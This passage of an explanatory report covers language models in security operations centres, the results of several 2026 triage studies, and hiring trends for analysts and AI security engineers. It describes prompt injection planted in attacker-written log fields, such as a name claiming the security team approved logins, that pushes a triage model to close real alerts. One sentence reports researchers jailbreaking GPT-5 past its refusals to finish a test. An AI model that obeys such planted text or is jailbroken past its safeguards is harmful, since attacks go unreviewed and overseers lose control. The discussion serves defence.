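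The number of analysts using the model grew steadily, from four in the first month to 25 in February 2024, and daily queries rose from fewer than 10 to more than 30. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were light users. Thirteen stopped using the model after a month or two, mostly without any sign of frustration, though one stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after the model refused a request.

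The study covers volunteers at one company who used GPT-4, a model that is now more than three years old. It didn't measure whether GPT-4's answers were correct or whether analysts worked faster. CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the research, plans to follow up with two years of data and the analysts' own accounts, according to its *AI cybersecurity study*.

### What SOC staff would hand over

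Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, and the interviews cover newer models. The interviewees described 15 uses for language models, which Thurner and colleagues sort into six groups. Some of the uses were already in operation and others were only imagined.

| Group | Uses | Interviewees' views |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | Writing security tools and detection rules | Saves time, but the models didn't know enough about customers' systems to write good rules |
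| Detection | Finding unusual events in logs, recognising phishing emails | Too unpredictable and too much data for raising alarms; more promising for phishing |
| Incident analysis | Sorting alerts, analysing malware, writing searches for threat hunting | Most wanted help with triage but not automatic decisions |
| Incident response | Planning, taking action automatically, writing reports | Reports were practical and valuable; automatic action divided opinion |
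| Communication | Explaining incidents to executives and customers | Useful, but a modest gain |
| Knowledge | Summarising reports of new threats, explaining unfamiliar systems, training new staff | Very useful, especially the summaries |

The interviewees were happiest to let a model handle writing, where a person can read the result before it does any harm. One SOC was testing a model for incident reports when the researchers first spoke to its engineer, and it later put the model into regular use. Reports still need checking. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or got facts wrong. The paper adds that summaries written by an analyst and a model together could save effort and read better.

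Most interviewees wouldn't let a model decide whether an incident was real. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft, because both involve large encrypted transfers at night and the model didn't have access to the backup schedule. About half the interviewees blamed such mistakes more on the SOC, for not giving the model the right information, than on the model. They are experts in security, not language models, so they may be wrong about the cause.

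The analysts disagreed about automatic action. One considered it too risky, while another thought delay was worse, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. At a company with more than 150,000 employees, a model already handled part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, where one account logs in from two distant places in less time than the trip would take.

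### Why the worry moved from false alarms to missed attacks

One security chief told Thurner and colleagues, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A false alarm wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but if a model closes an alert about a real attack, nobody may look at it again. Wrongly closed alerts matter more as SOC staff hand more decisions to a model.

Over-reliance got the highest risk rating in almost every interview, above made-up answers. One manager said that if the model's answers kept turning out to be right, staff could skip one check, then more, until the model was making decisions that nobody meant to give it. A few interviewees admitted they didn't always check its output. Tiredness and time pressure, which already lead analysts to skim alerts, also make them more likely to accept a model's answer.

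Most interviewees wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. That is sensible for each alert, but harmless events vastly outnumber attacks, so even a slight bias towards false alarms could fill the queue again. Some interviewees also argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, which is a problem if, as others thought, models help junior staff most.

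Nearly all of them suggested having the model look up relevant documents before answering, so that it would have information such as the backup schedule. Only one reported using such a system.

### What experiments measured in 2026

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 25 incidents from websites that train analysts. Each model could run investigators' tools and had to answer questions such as which address an attacker had scanned from. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions about each incident, but got every answer right in only eight incidents. GPT-5 did so in five.

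Those results are compatible because each incident had about nine questions. If each answer independently had an 82% chance of being right, the chance of getting all nine right would be 0.82^9, or about 17%, which is roughly four incidents in 25. Claude did better than that because its mistakes came in clusters. A model that failed to extract a malicious file from network traffic, for example, also got the later questions about that file wrong.

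Wrong commands were another common cause of failure, and the weakest models repeated the same command until they ran out of turns. Giving a model one question at a time helped. On evidence from computers' memory, this raised GPT-5's score from 62% to 76%. Summarising long tool output also helped, especially with older models that could take in less text.

GPT-5 initially blocked some of the work as a policy violation, so the researchers used a jailbreak to finish the test. Such refusals also hindered Hugging Face's staff. A SOC therefore needs to check for refusals before an incident and arrange approved access or a model of its own.

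The models did much better at sorting alerts than at full investigations. GPT-5 judged 132 of 135 alerts correctly. It flagged none of the 80 harmless alerts as attacks, but it missed three of the 55 real attacks. Jajodia and colleagues supplied the relevant network traffic with each alert, though, so the models didn't have to search for it.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 without that help. The model received one alert at a time and could search a SIEM holding four days of records from a simulated company under attack. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack. The researchers tried five common ways of organising the model's work, from a quick look to repeated self-checking. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

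The model missed many attacks after its searches found nothing. With one method, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. The model also searched about as much before closing an alert as before escalating it, although a closed alert may get no further review.

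Asking the model to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones. The model often reinterpreted the same evidence without finding anything new.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which divides the work among three copies of the model. The first gathers evidence and gives a verdict. The second challenges the verdict without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and the third makes the final decision. To close an alert, the system needs either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a sufficiently complete search. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It took about 13 seconds and 11 cents per alert.

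Most of the improvement in catching attacks probably came from how the first copy gathered and recorded evidence, rather than from the argument between the copies. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the first copy working alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system. Adding the other two copies cut false alarms from five to one.

The 3.1% also depends heavily on the kind of attack. Website scanning produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and AIDA missed four of the other five. In a second simulated company, with a wider range of attacks, it missed one of 20. The results are encouraging, but a SOC would want many more examples of the later, more damaging stages of an attack before letting the system close alerts on its own.

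In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier system on investigations from working SOCs. A single agent had a false-positive rate of 24.9%, and dividing the work among specialised agents with the same tools cut it to 14.2%. The median time per alert rose from 45 seconds to about two and a half minutes, which is still faster than many analysts.

All these experiments used models older than the best ones sold in December 2026. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and suppliers had by then withdrawn two of the 11 models in Jajodia and colleagues' test. Newer models would probably do better, since GPT-5 averaged 81% on the incident questions and the older GPT-4o averaged 58%. But how a system uses its model also matters. In AIDA, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts, while some much larger open-weight models did worse.

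### Use in SOCs, and what staff think of it

Crowley reports that 79% of SOCs in the 2026 SANS survey used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. If both figures are shares of all respondents, 43% used AI without a defined workflow. Crowley's *How to Implement an AI Security Operations Center* puts the 2025 share at 40%, so SOCs don't seem to be getting more organised about using AI. The 79% includes SOCs that use only older machine learning tools, so it doesn't show how many use language models.

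Muncaster reports that in the same survey, 38% used suppliers' AI tools without customising them, 31% customised existing tools and 20% built their own. An uncustomised tool is unlikely to have a particular company's backup schedule.

Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* reports on a separate SANS survey about AI, in which 78% of organisations used AI in their security strategy in 2026, up from 50% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share reporting "significant shortcomings" in threat detection and response rose from 45% to 63%. The tools may not have become worse, since more users will also find more faults.

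SOC staff seem to like working with AI. *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 500 people at organisations that already used it. Nearly nine in ten said AI had made their work more satisfying. The survey's sponsor, Swimlane, sells security automation software and has an interest in that answer, but some other findings are less favourable.

About a quarter of respondents said AI had held back their security skills, yet 91% of them found their work more satisfying, compared with 92% of those who said AI had helped them learn. A manager who asks only whether analysts are happy would miss the problem. Nearly half of all respondents expected entry-level jobs to become harder to get, although the most common prediction was that new jobs would appear in overseeing and checking AI. Junior analysts have learned what normal activity looks like from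 repetitive cases, which are the first ones a SOC hands to a model. If juniors no longer work these cases, employers will have to replace that experience with deliberate training.

More than 90% of respondents were confident that they could catch a wrong or incomplete recommendation. The survey didn't test this, and there is some reason to doubt it, because the SOC staff in Moosmann and colleagues' study could rarely explain their decisions correctly. Swimlane's respondents may trust themselves more than their colleagues, since they also named over-reliance as their biggest worry about using more AI.

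### Attackers can write to the tool

A triage tool has to read text that attackers wrote. Someone who tries to log in to a company's server chooses the username that appears in the log, and someone who sends a phishing email writes the whole message. Either person could include a prompt injection, such as a claim that the security team approved this activity and the alert can be closed.

An attacker who wants to fool a triage tool needs only a wrong verdict, whereas the attacker in EchoLeak needed a way to get data out of the company. Cutting off the tool's internet access would help protect the company's data, but it wouldn't stop the tool from wrongly closing the alert.

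The 2026 experiments found low error rates but didn't test this threat. Their alerts came from existing recordings of attacks that weren't designed to deceive these triage systems. AIDA's three copies all read evidence from the same logs, so one planted sentence could reach all of them. Wei and colleagues name prompt injection as a weakness of their system, and Tsegai and colleagues recommend access controls and human review for decisions with serious consequences.

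The red teamers that Thurner and colleagues interviewed were especially worried about tools with broad permissions, and one had found a misconfigured Copilot that revealed every employee's salary. Another asked for written procedures for responding to attacks on language models. Almost all interviewees favoured running the model on the company's own servers for privacy, but this doesn't stop prompt injection, because the attacker's text still arrives in the logs.

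An AI security engineer can limit the damage by restricting what the tool may do. The engineer could give it read-only access to logs, let it close only minor alerts of kinds it has handled well in tests, and require an analyst's approval before it isolates a server. At an outsourced SOC, each customer's data should also stay separate, so that an injection in one customer's logs can't expose another customer's data.

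The engineer also has to find out how many attacks the tool misses, which is difficult because a closed alert looks like a success. Suppose the tool closes 1,000 alerts a day and one of them is a real attack. An analyst who rechecks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Planted attacks are more informative. If the red team sets off 100 alerts and the tool closes 20, the engineer knows there is a serious problem. Some planted attacks should include text meant to mislead the model, in every field that an outsider can write to.

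Analysts have to help with this work because they know which alerts would be dangerous to close and are likely to be the first to notice when the tool starts making odd decisions. The engineer can then work out whether the cause is a missing record, a new version of the model or an attacker's instruction.

### One login alert, from arrival to closure

Tsegai and colleagues describe an alert about a user, Rebecca Blake, whose account logged in to the simulated company's mail server. The model's steps in the table come from their experiment. The analyst's and engineer's steps illustrate what they might do in a working SOC.

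| Stage | Model | Security analyst | AI security engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | | Lists the kinds of alert that always need a person | Limits the tool to searching logs and recommending a verdict |
| Arrival | Receives the alert, rated 3 out of 15 for severity | Works on more urgent alerts | Has set the tool to record the versions of the model and its instructions |
| Investigation | Finds seven successful logins from one internal address within three minutes | | Has set the tool to save every search, including empty ones |
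| First verdict | Calls the logins an attack, because they came too fast for a person | | |
| Challenge | A second copy finds no failed logins and no outside address, and suggests a mail program reconnecting | | |
| Decision | A third copy calls the alert a false alarm | Reads the evidence and checks the EDR records for the computer that logged in | |
| Closure | Drafts a note | Corrects the note and closes the alert | Adds the alert to the tests that run whenever the model changes |

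The model reported a confidence of 0.95 in its first verdict, which was wrong, and 0.90 in its final verdict, which was correct. An analyst who chose the verdict with the higher confidence would have chosen the wrong one.

The analyst should check the EDR records because a thief with Blake's password, working from an infected computer in the office, could produce the same seven logins. The mail server's records wouldn't show whether the logins came from a thief or a mail program, but the EDR records might, by showing which program made the connections. No SOC would have the resources to do this check for every minor alert, so the analyst might reserve it for accounts with access to money or sensitive data.

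Suppose a thief's mail program sends the server, in place of its name, a sentence saying that the security team approved these logins. If the tool reads the name field, it may recommend closing the alert. The engineer could remove that field from the tool's input, but the thief might find another field to write in. A better rule is to accept approvals only from the company's own change records, which outsiders can't write to, and to have ordinary software look them up.

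If the analyst discovers the stolen password, they revoke it and isolate the infected computer. The engineer then searches the tool's saved records for the planted sentence to find any other alerts the tool recommended closing after reading it. The analyst reopens those alerts.

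## What job adverts and official frameworks say about the two jobs

In a small company, the analyst who checks a suspicious login might also secure the triage tool. Larger employers have to decide whether to hire two people, what to call them and what to put in the adverts. US government guidance helps much more with the analyst's job than with the AI security engineer's.

### The NICE framework lists tasks for only one of them

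The NICE framework classes the analyst's job as a work role, Defensive Cybersecurity, with a list of tasks that an employer can copy into an advert. It classes AI Security as a competency area, which lists what people should know and be able to do but doesn't list tasks.

NIST created the AI Security area in March 2024 with only a title and a description. In December 2025 it added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements, according to *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (NIST, 2025). NIST wrote 38 of these 90 statements for the update. The other 52, more than half, were already in the framework as knowledge or skills for cybersecurity in general.

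NIST also changed the description. The earlier version, which CISA reproduces, covered securing AI against cyberattacks, containing it where people use it, and countering AI or users with malicious intent. Those tasks make up much of an AI security engineer's work. The new version covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, to get the most benefit with the least risk. It would also fit people outside security, such as an accountant who knows not to paste customers' records into a chatbot.

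In NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, Karen Wetzel of the NICE team describes the competency area as a broad, basic set of knowledge and skills. Under NIST's wider plan, more specialised AI work would go into new or existing work roles. Some of that work would concern "security of AI" and some "security through AI", a division much like the Secure and Defend categories in NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile.

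NIST hasn't yet created a work role for AI security. Its *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), released on 28 April, added a role for managing supply-chain risk, which overlaps with the engineer's work on outside models and packages. The other two roles listed in the *NICE Framework Public Comments* that winter were for general risk management and for running training programmes. Version 2.2.0 is the newest in NIST's *Change Logs*, and no later version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

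SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports that 56% of surveyed organisations used NICE or its European counterpart to define security jobs, up from 46% a year earlier. When hiring, these employers can look up an analyst's tasks in the framework, but they have to write their own list for an AI security engineer.

A bank still describes these jobs very differently from a hospital, according to Scott Beale, the head of ISC2, a non-profit association that certifies security professionals (Poireault, 2026, *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*). ISC2 has gathered a group of employers and other organisations to produce guidance on writing such job descriptions, and hopes to have the first guidance by spring 2027. It also expects to launch its first AI security certification early that year (Poireault, 2026, *First ISC2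 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027*).

### Four new titles and five familiar ones

Job adverts show what employers do in the meantime. The SANS Institute (2026) screened 10,643 of them in September 2026 for a guide to ten AI security roles. Employers were hiring for four of the roles under their own titles:

- AI/ML Security Engineer
- AI Red Team Engineer
- AI Security Architect
- AI Governance and Security Risk Lead

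Five more were existing security jobs with AI duties added. The tenth was work that employers needed done but hadn't given a title. SANS concludes that most of this market doesn't look like a new job, and that an advert for a SOC analyst or penetration tester may now include some AI work.

SANS sells training and matches each role in the guide to its own courses and certifications, so it has a reason to present AI security as something existing staff can move into by taking a course. It gives good evidence that the titles exist, because it read each advert it used and names the employers. Its four-to-five split is less informative, because SANS chose how to divide the work into ten roles, and four of those roles could account for far more or less than 40% of the hiring.

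The number of specialist jobs is also uncertain. In March, SANS's research chief, Rob T. Lee, reported more than 2,500 open adverts for AI/ML security engineers on job platforms. In October, *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (Geller, 2026) described SANS's new tracker as showing demand for "hundreds" of AI security specialists. The difference may come from how the adverts were counted rather than from a fall in hiring. A search on a job platform can return adverts that merely contain the search terms, and SANS would have rejected those when it read them.

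### Why the figures for AI in job adverts disagree

Two larger counts cover all cybersecurity jobs. One is *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) by CyberSN, a US company that helps employers recruit security staff. The other, by the AI Workforce Consortium, covers the G7 countries, seven large economies including the US. Cisco founded the consortium with companies including Google, IBM and Microsoft. The consortium's figures in the table come from Markovic (2026), *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year*.

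| | CyberSN | AI Workforce Consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | US | G7 |
| Period | January to September 2026 | October 2025 to March 2026 |
| What it counted | Adverts that mention AI or machine learning | Adverts that require AI skills |
| Share of adverts | 14.6% | 28.5% |
| Share in the same months a year earlier | 15.1% | 14.2% |
| Demand for cybersecurity staff | 235,786 adverts, down 26.4% from a year earlier | Up 9.5% in the six months to March 2026 |

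Differences in what was counted and when don't explain the gap between CyberSN's 14.6% and the consortium's 28.5%. The consortium counted adverts that require AI skills, and CyberSN counted adverts that mention AI. An advert that requires AI skills should also mention AI, so the consortium should have found the lower share. CyberSN's period also runs six months later, which should have raised its figure, since the share in its data had reached 20.0% by September.

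The difference more likely comes from the countries covered and from how each group labelled adverts. Two recruitment companies, Cornerstone and Indeed, supplied the consortium's data, while CyberSN used adverts collected by another firm, JobSpikr. A long list of AI skills will match more adverts than a short list of AI terms. The two groups may also count different jobs as cybersecurity.

The same differences may explain why one found a shrinking market and the other a growing one. The periods they cover overlap only from January to March 2026, and growth in other G7 countries could have outweighed a fall in the US.

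Both percentages include adverts for analysts who will use language models to sort alerts as well as adverts for engineers who will protect those models, so neither measures demand for AI security engineers.

In CyberSN's breakdown by type of work, 23.3% of adverts for offensive work, such as red teaming, mentioned AI, compared with 11.3% of those for defence, the group that includes security analysts. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, adverts for security analysts fell by 11.3%, while those for application security engineers, who protect software products, rose by 9.9%. These changes cover only one quarter, though, and adverts for penetration testers fell by 26.6% even as AI became more common in offensive work.

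Employers still advertise for many analysts. SOC analyst was the third most common job title in the consortium's data, at 12% of adverts, behind security engineer and a combined category of cybersecurity engineers and analysts.

### Cuts to analyst jobs, and official forecasts

The SANS workforce survey of 947 respondents found that, among organisations where roles had changed, 32% had reduced SOC and security analyst roles. The figure is a share of those organisations, so it doesn't mean that a third of analysts lost their jobs.

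SANS also reports that AI had affected team size or roles at 74% of organisations. If the 32% that cut analyst roles is a share of that group, about 24% of all organisations cut them (0.32 × 0.74). Only 16% reported a smaller headcount because of AI, so some employers presumably moved analysts to other work or replaced them with other specialists. Among organisations that added roles, 32% had hired AI security engineers. Most respondents were security leaders, who would know about the cuts but might describe them more favourably than analysts would.

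The official US figures don't separate the two jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts "information security analysts", a much wider group than the people who work in a SOC, and has no category for AI security engineers. It projected that this group would grow by 29% from 2024 to 2034, and put its median pay at $124,910 a year in May 2024. The Bureau's newer *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.5% for all US jobs from 2025 to 2035. It forecasts 8.6% for professional, scientific and technical services, partly because of demand for AI systems.

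A forecast of 29% growth over ten years is compatible with a 26.4% fall in adverts over one year. Employers may, for example, advertise less because fewer people are leaving, and a ten-year projection isn't meant to predict each year's change.

AI skills seem to go with higher pay. Markovic reports that median pay in US adverts asking for them was 14.9% higher than in all cybersecurity adverts. Some of that premium may be for seniority, because employers who want AI skills may also want experience. ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* gives SANS pay figures for specialists, including up to $220,000 for an AI red teamer and up to $185,000 for an AI supply-chain security engineer. These figures are the top of each pay range, so comparing them with the Bureau's median would exaggerate the difference.

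### The case for treating AI red teaming as a branch of cybersecurity

Employers' habits don't settle how the work ought to be organised. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a specialised form of conventional, or "cyber", red teaming, and that the two kinds of team should merge. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Most AI products are models surrounded by ordinary software, and attackers go for the weakest part, whichever kind it is. A red team is supposed to behave like an attacker, so one that tests only the model or only the software isn't doing its job.
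2. Cybersecurity already has what AI red teams lack, such as agreed rules for tests, structured threat models, procedures for reporting flaws and well-maintained tools. Extending these to AI would be quicker and cheaper than starting again.
3. AI can fit into that system, because AI products contain more and more ordinary software and their flaws often come from how the parts interact.
4. Cyber red teams have to learn about AI anyway. They previously adapted to the internet, cloud computing and networked devices, and AI red teamers could speed up the process this time.

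They cite the review of 99 AI and 69 conventional red-teaming papers as evidence of the divide. No AI paper reported attacking conventional components, and no conventional paper reported attacking AI ones.

Part of this result follows from how the papers were sorted, since a paper is unlikely to be classed as AI red teaming unless it attacks some AI. The comparison does show that the two groups of researchers seldom write about each other's methods. Finding out whether a merged team would find more flaws would take a trial in which merged and separate teams tested the same products.

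A more concrete example of poor coordination began when researchers found a way to extract training data from a language model. They told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Better sharing of reports might have prevented this, although a reporting centre just for AI could also have passed on the warning.

Some of their opponents want a separate centre, along with AI bug bounties with their own rules for testers. They argue that AI systems are fundamentally different from other software, and that cybersecurity's procedures could impose the wrong structure while the technology is still changing fast.

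Sinha and colleagues accept that AI does tasks ordinary software handles badly, such as recognising objects, and that it fails in ways people don't predict and its developers often can't explain. But they argue that some conventional software is also opaque to testers, who may not have its source code, and that attackers don't care whether a weakness counts as an AI problem. Even a system built entirely from secure parts can be insecure because of how the parts work together.

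The reply is strong on how to test a finished product but weaker on the fourth premise. The internet and cloud computing changed where programs ran and who could reach them, but people still wrote the programs' rules. A model's rules come from training, so its flaws often can't be patched in the usual way. So past success in adapting is only moderate evidence that cyber red teams will adapt to AI as easily.

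### From red teams to analysts and engineers

The argument about red teams only partly applies to security analysts and AI security engineers, but its premise that attackers exploit the weakest part of a system does apply. The EchoLeak attack combined a prompt injection with gaps in a link filter, and the attackers behind the LiteLLM compromise stole keys to AI models through an ordinary software package. An organisation whose analysts never spoke to its AI security engineers would have handled either case badly.

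But AI and cyber red teamers both attack systems with permission and report what they find, whereas analysts and AI security engineers do different work from each other. Conventional security has long kept monitoring separate from engineering too. If Sinha and colleagues are right, an AI security engineer is a kind of security engineer, much as an application security engineer is, but that doesn't make the engineer an analyst with extra training.

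The opposing view is most convincing for work that has no close equivalent in a SOC, such as deciding whether to retrain a poisoned model or judging a chatbot's answer to someone in distress. That work needs its own experts, but it is less clear that it needs its own institutions. Microsoft and Aim Security handled EchoLeak through the ordinary public register of vulnerabilities, which worked well enough for a data leak but would suit a biased or harmful answer much less.

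One security organisation with different specialists is probably the most sensible arrangement for most employers. The adverts in SANS's guide fit this, since employers use new titles for engineers and architects but mostly add AI duties to existing jobs.

### What practitioners know about attacks on models

Machine learning practitioners and security staff both have gaps in their knowledge. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises several earlier interview studies. One, covering 28 organisations, found that most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine learning systems. Another, with 72 participants, found that machine learning practitioners had little awareness of security and privacy threats because they prioritised making the product work. A third found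 that people at small companies often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems.

Kakkad and colleagues also surveyed 12 professionals. Those who had studied or worked in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning. The researchers found no such link for study or work in machine learning, and concluded that security education matters most.

The survey is too small to support that conclusion. The usual test for a link is a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a link at least this strong would appear less than 5% of the time if none existed. Security work experience passed this test with a p-value of 0.035 and machine learning experience narrowly failed with 0.056, but that difference is trivial among 12 people. The researchers also ran six tests. If no links existed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 26% chance of at least one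 passing (1 − 0.95^6). People who worry about attacks may also be more likely to choose security work.

Their study of 15 students suggests a gap in security training. Security students often practise on capture-the-flag exercises, in which they break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Nine of the 15 had learned about attacks on websites this way, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning. The researchers wrote an exercise in which students poison a bakery chatbot's training data until the chatbot mistakes one cookie for another product. More of the students saw a connection between machine learning and security after trying this exercise and an easier one.

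### Moving from analyst to engineer

An analyst who wants to become an AI security engineer already has many useful skills. The table is a judgement based on what each job involves, since nobody seems to have followed analysts as they made this move.

| What an analyst can already do | How an AI security engineer uses it | What the analyst has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct an intrusion from logs | Find out which document made an assistant leak data | How software assembles a model's input, and why the same input can produce different answers |
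| Notice when an account has too much access | Limit what an agent's tools can do | How to design limits that hold even when an attacker controls the model's output |
| Recognise attackers' methods | Write a threat model | How poisoning, distillation and prompt injection work, and what access each requires |
| Tune a rule that raises too many false alarms | Test a filter for hostile prompts | How to measure attack success rates, including against attackers who adapt |
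| Write clear notes for the next shift | Turn a successful attack into a test that developers can repeat | Programming, and how developers train and deploy models |

Programming is likely to be the largest skill gap for analysts who have worked mainly with alert queues. Markovic lists Python among the five skills that appear most often in cybersecurity adverts involving AI. The others are writing prompts and managing what a model reads, AI security, coordinating AI agents, and running machine learning systems.

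An analyst looking for a syllabus can use NICE's knowledge and skill statements or NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft published on 9 November and open for comment until 18 December. The draft focuses on agents and classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of a model's life, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge.

Machine learning engineers can move into the job too. They know how to train and test models, but have to learn how attackers think, how to investigate an incident and when to save evidence before changing anything. The interview studies suggest that many of them have had little reason to learn this.

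Some work falls between the two jobs. Markovic describes an emerging kind of specialist who investigates AI systems after they fail or cause harm, examining training data and stored prompts as a conventional investigator would examine a disk. An experienced analyst would know how to conduct such an investigation but might not know how to interpret the evidence.

Getting that experience may become harder. Senior titles made up 6.7% of cybersecurity adverts in the consortium's data and junior titles only 0.7%. *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026) reports that security leaders most often had trouble finding entry-level candidates with hands-on experience of AI agents (49%) or with technical depth in cybersecurity (48%). Technical depth will be harder to gain as AI takes over routine alerts. The consortium recommends more internships and apprenticeships, and exercises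 in which students check an AI agent's work for mistakes.
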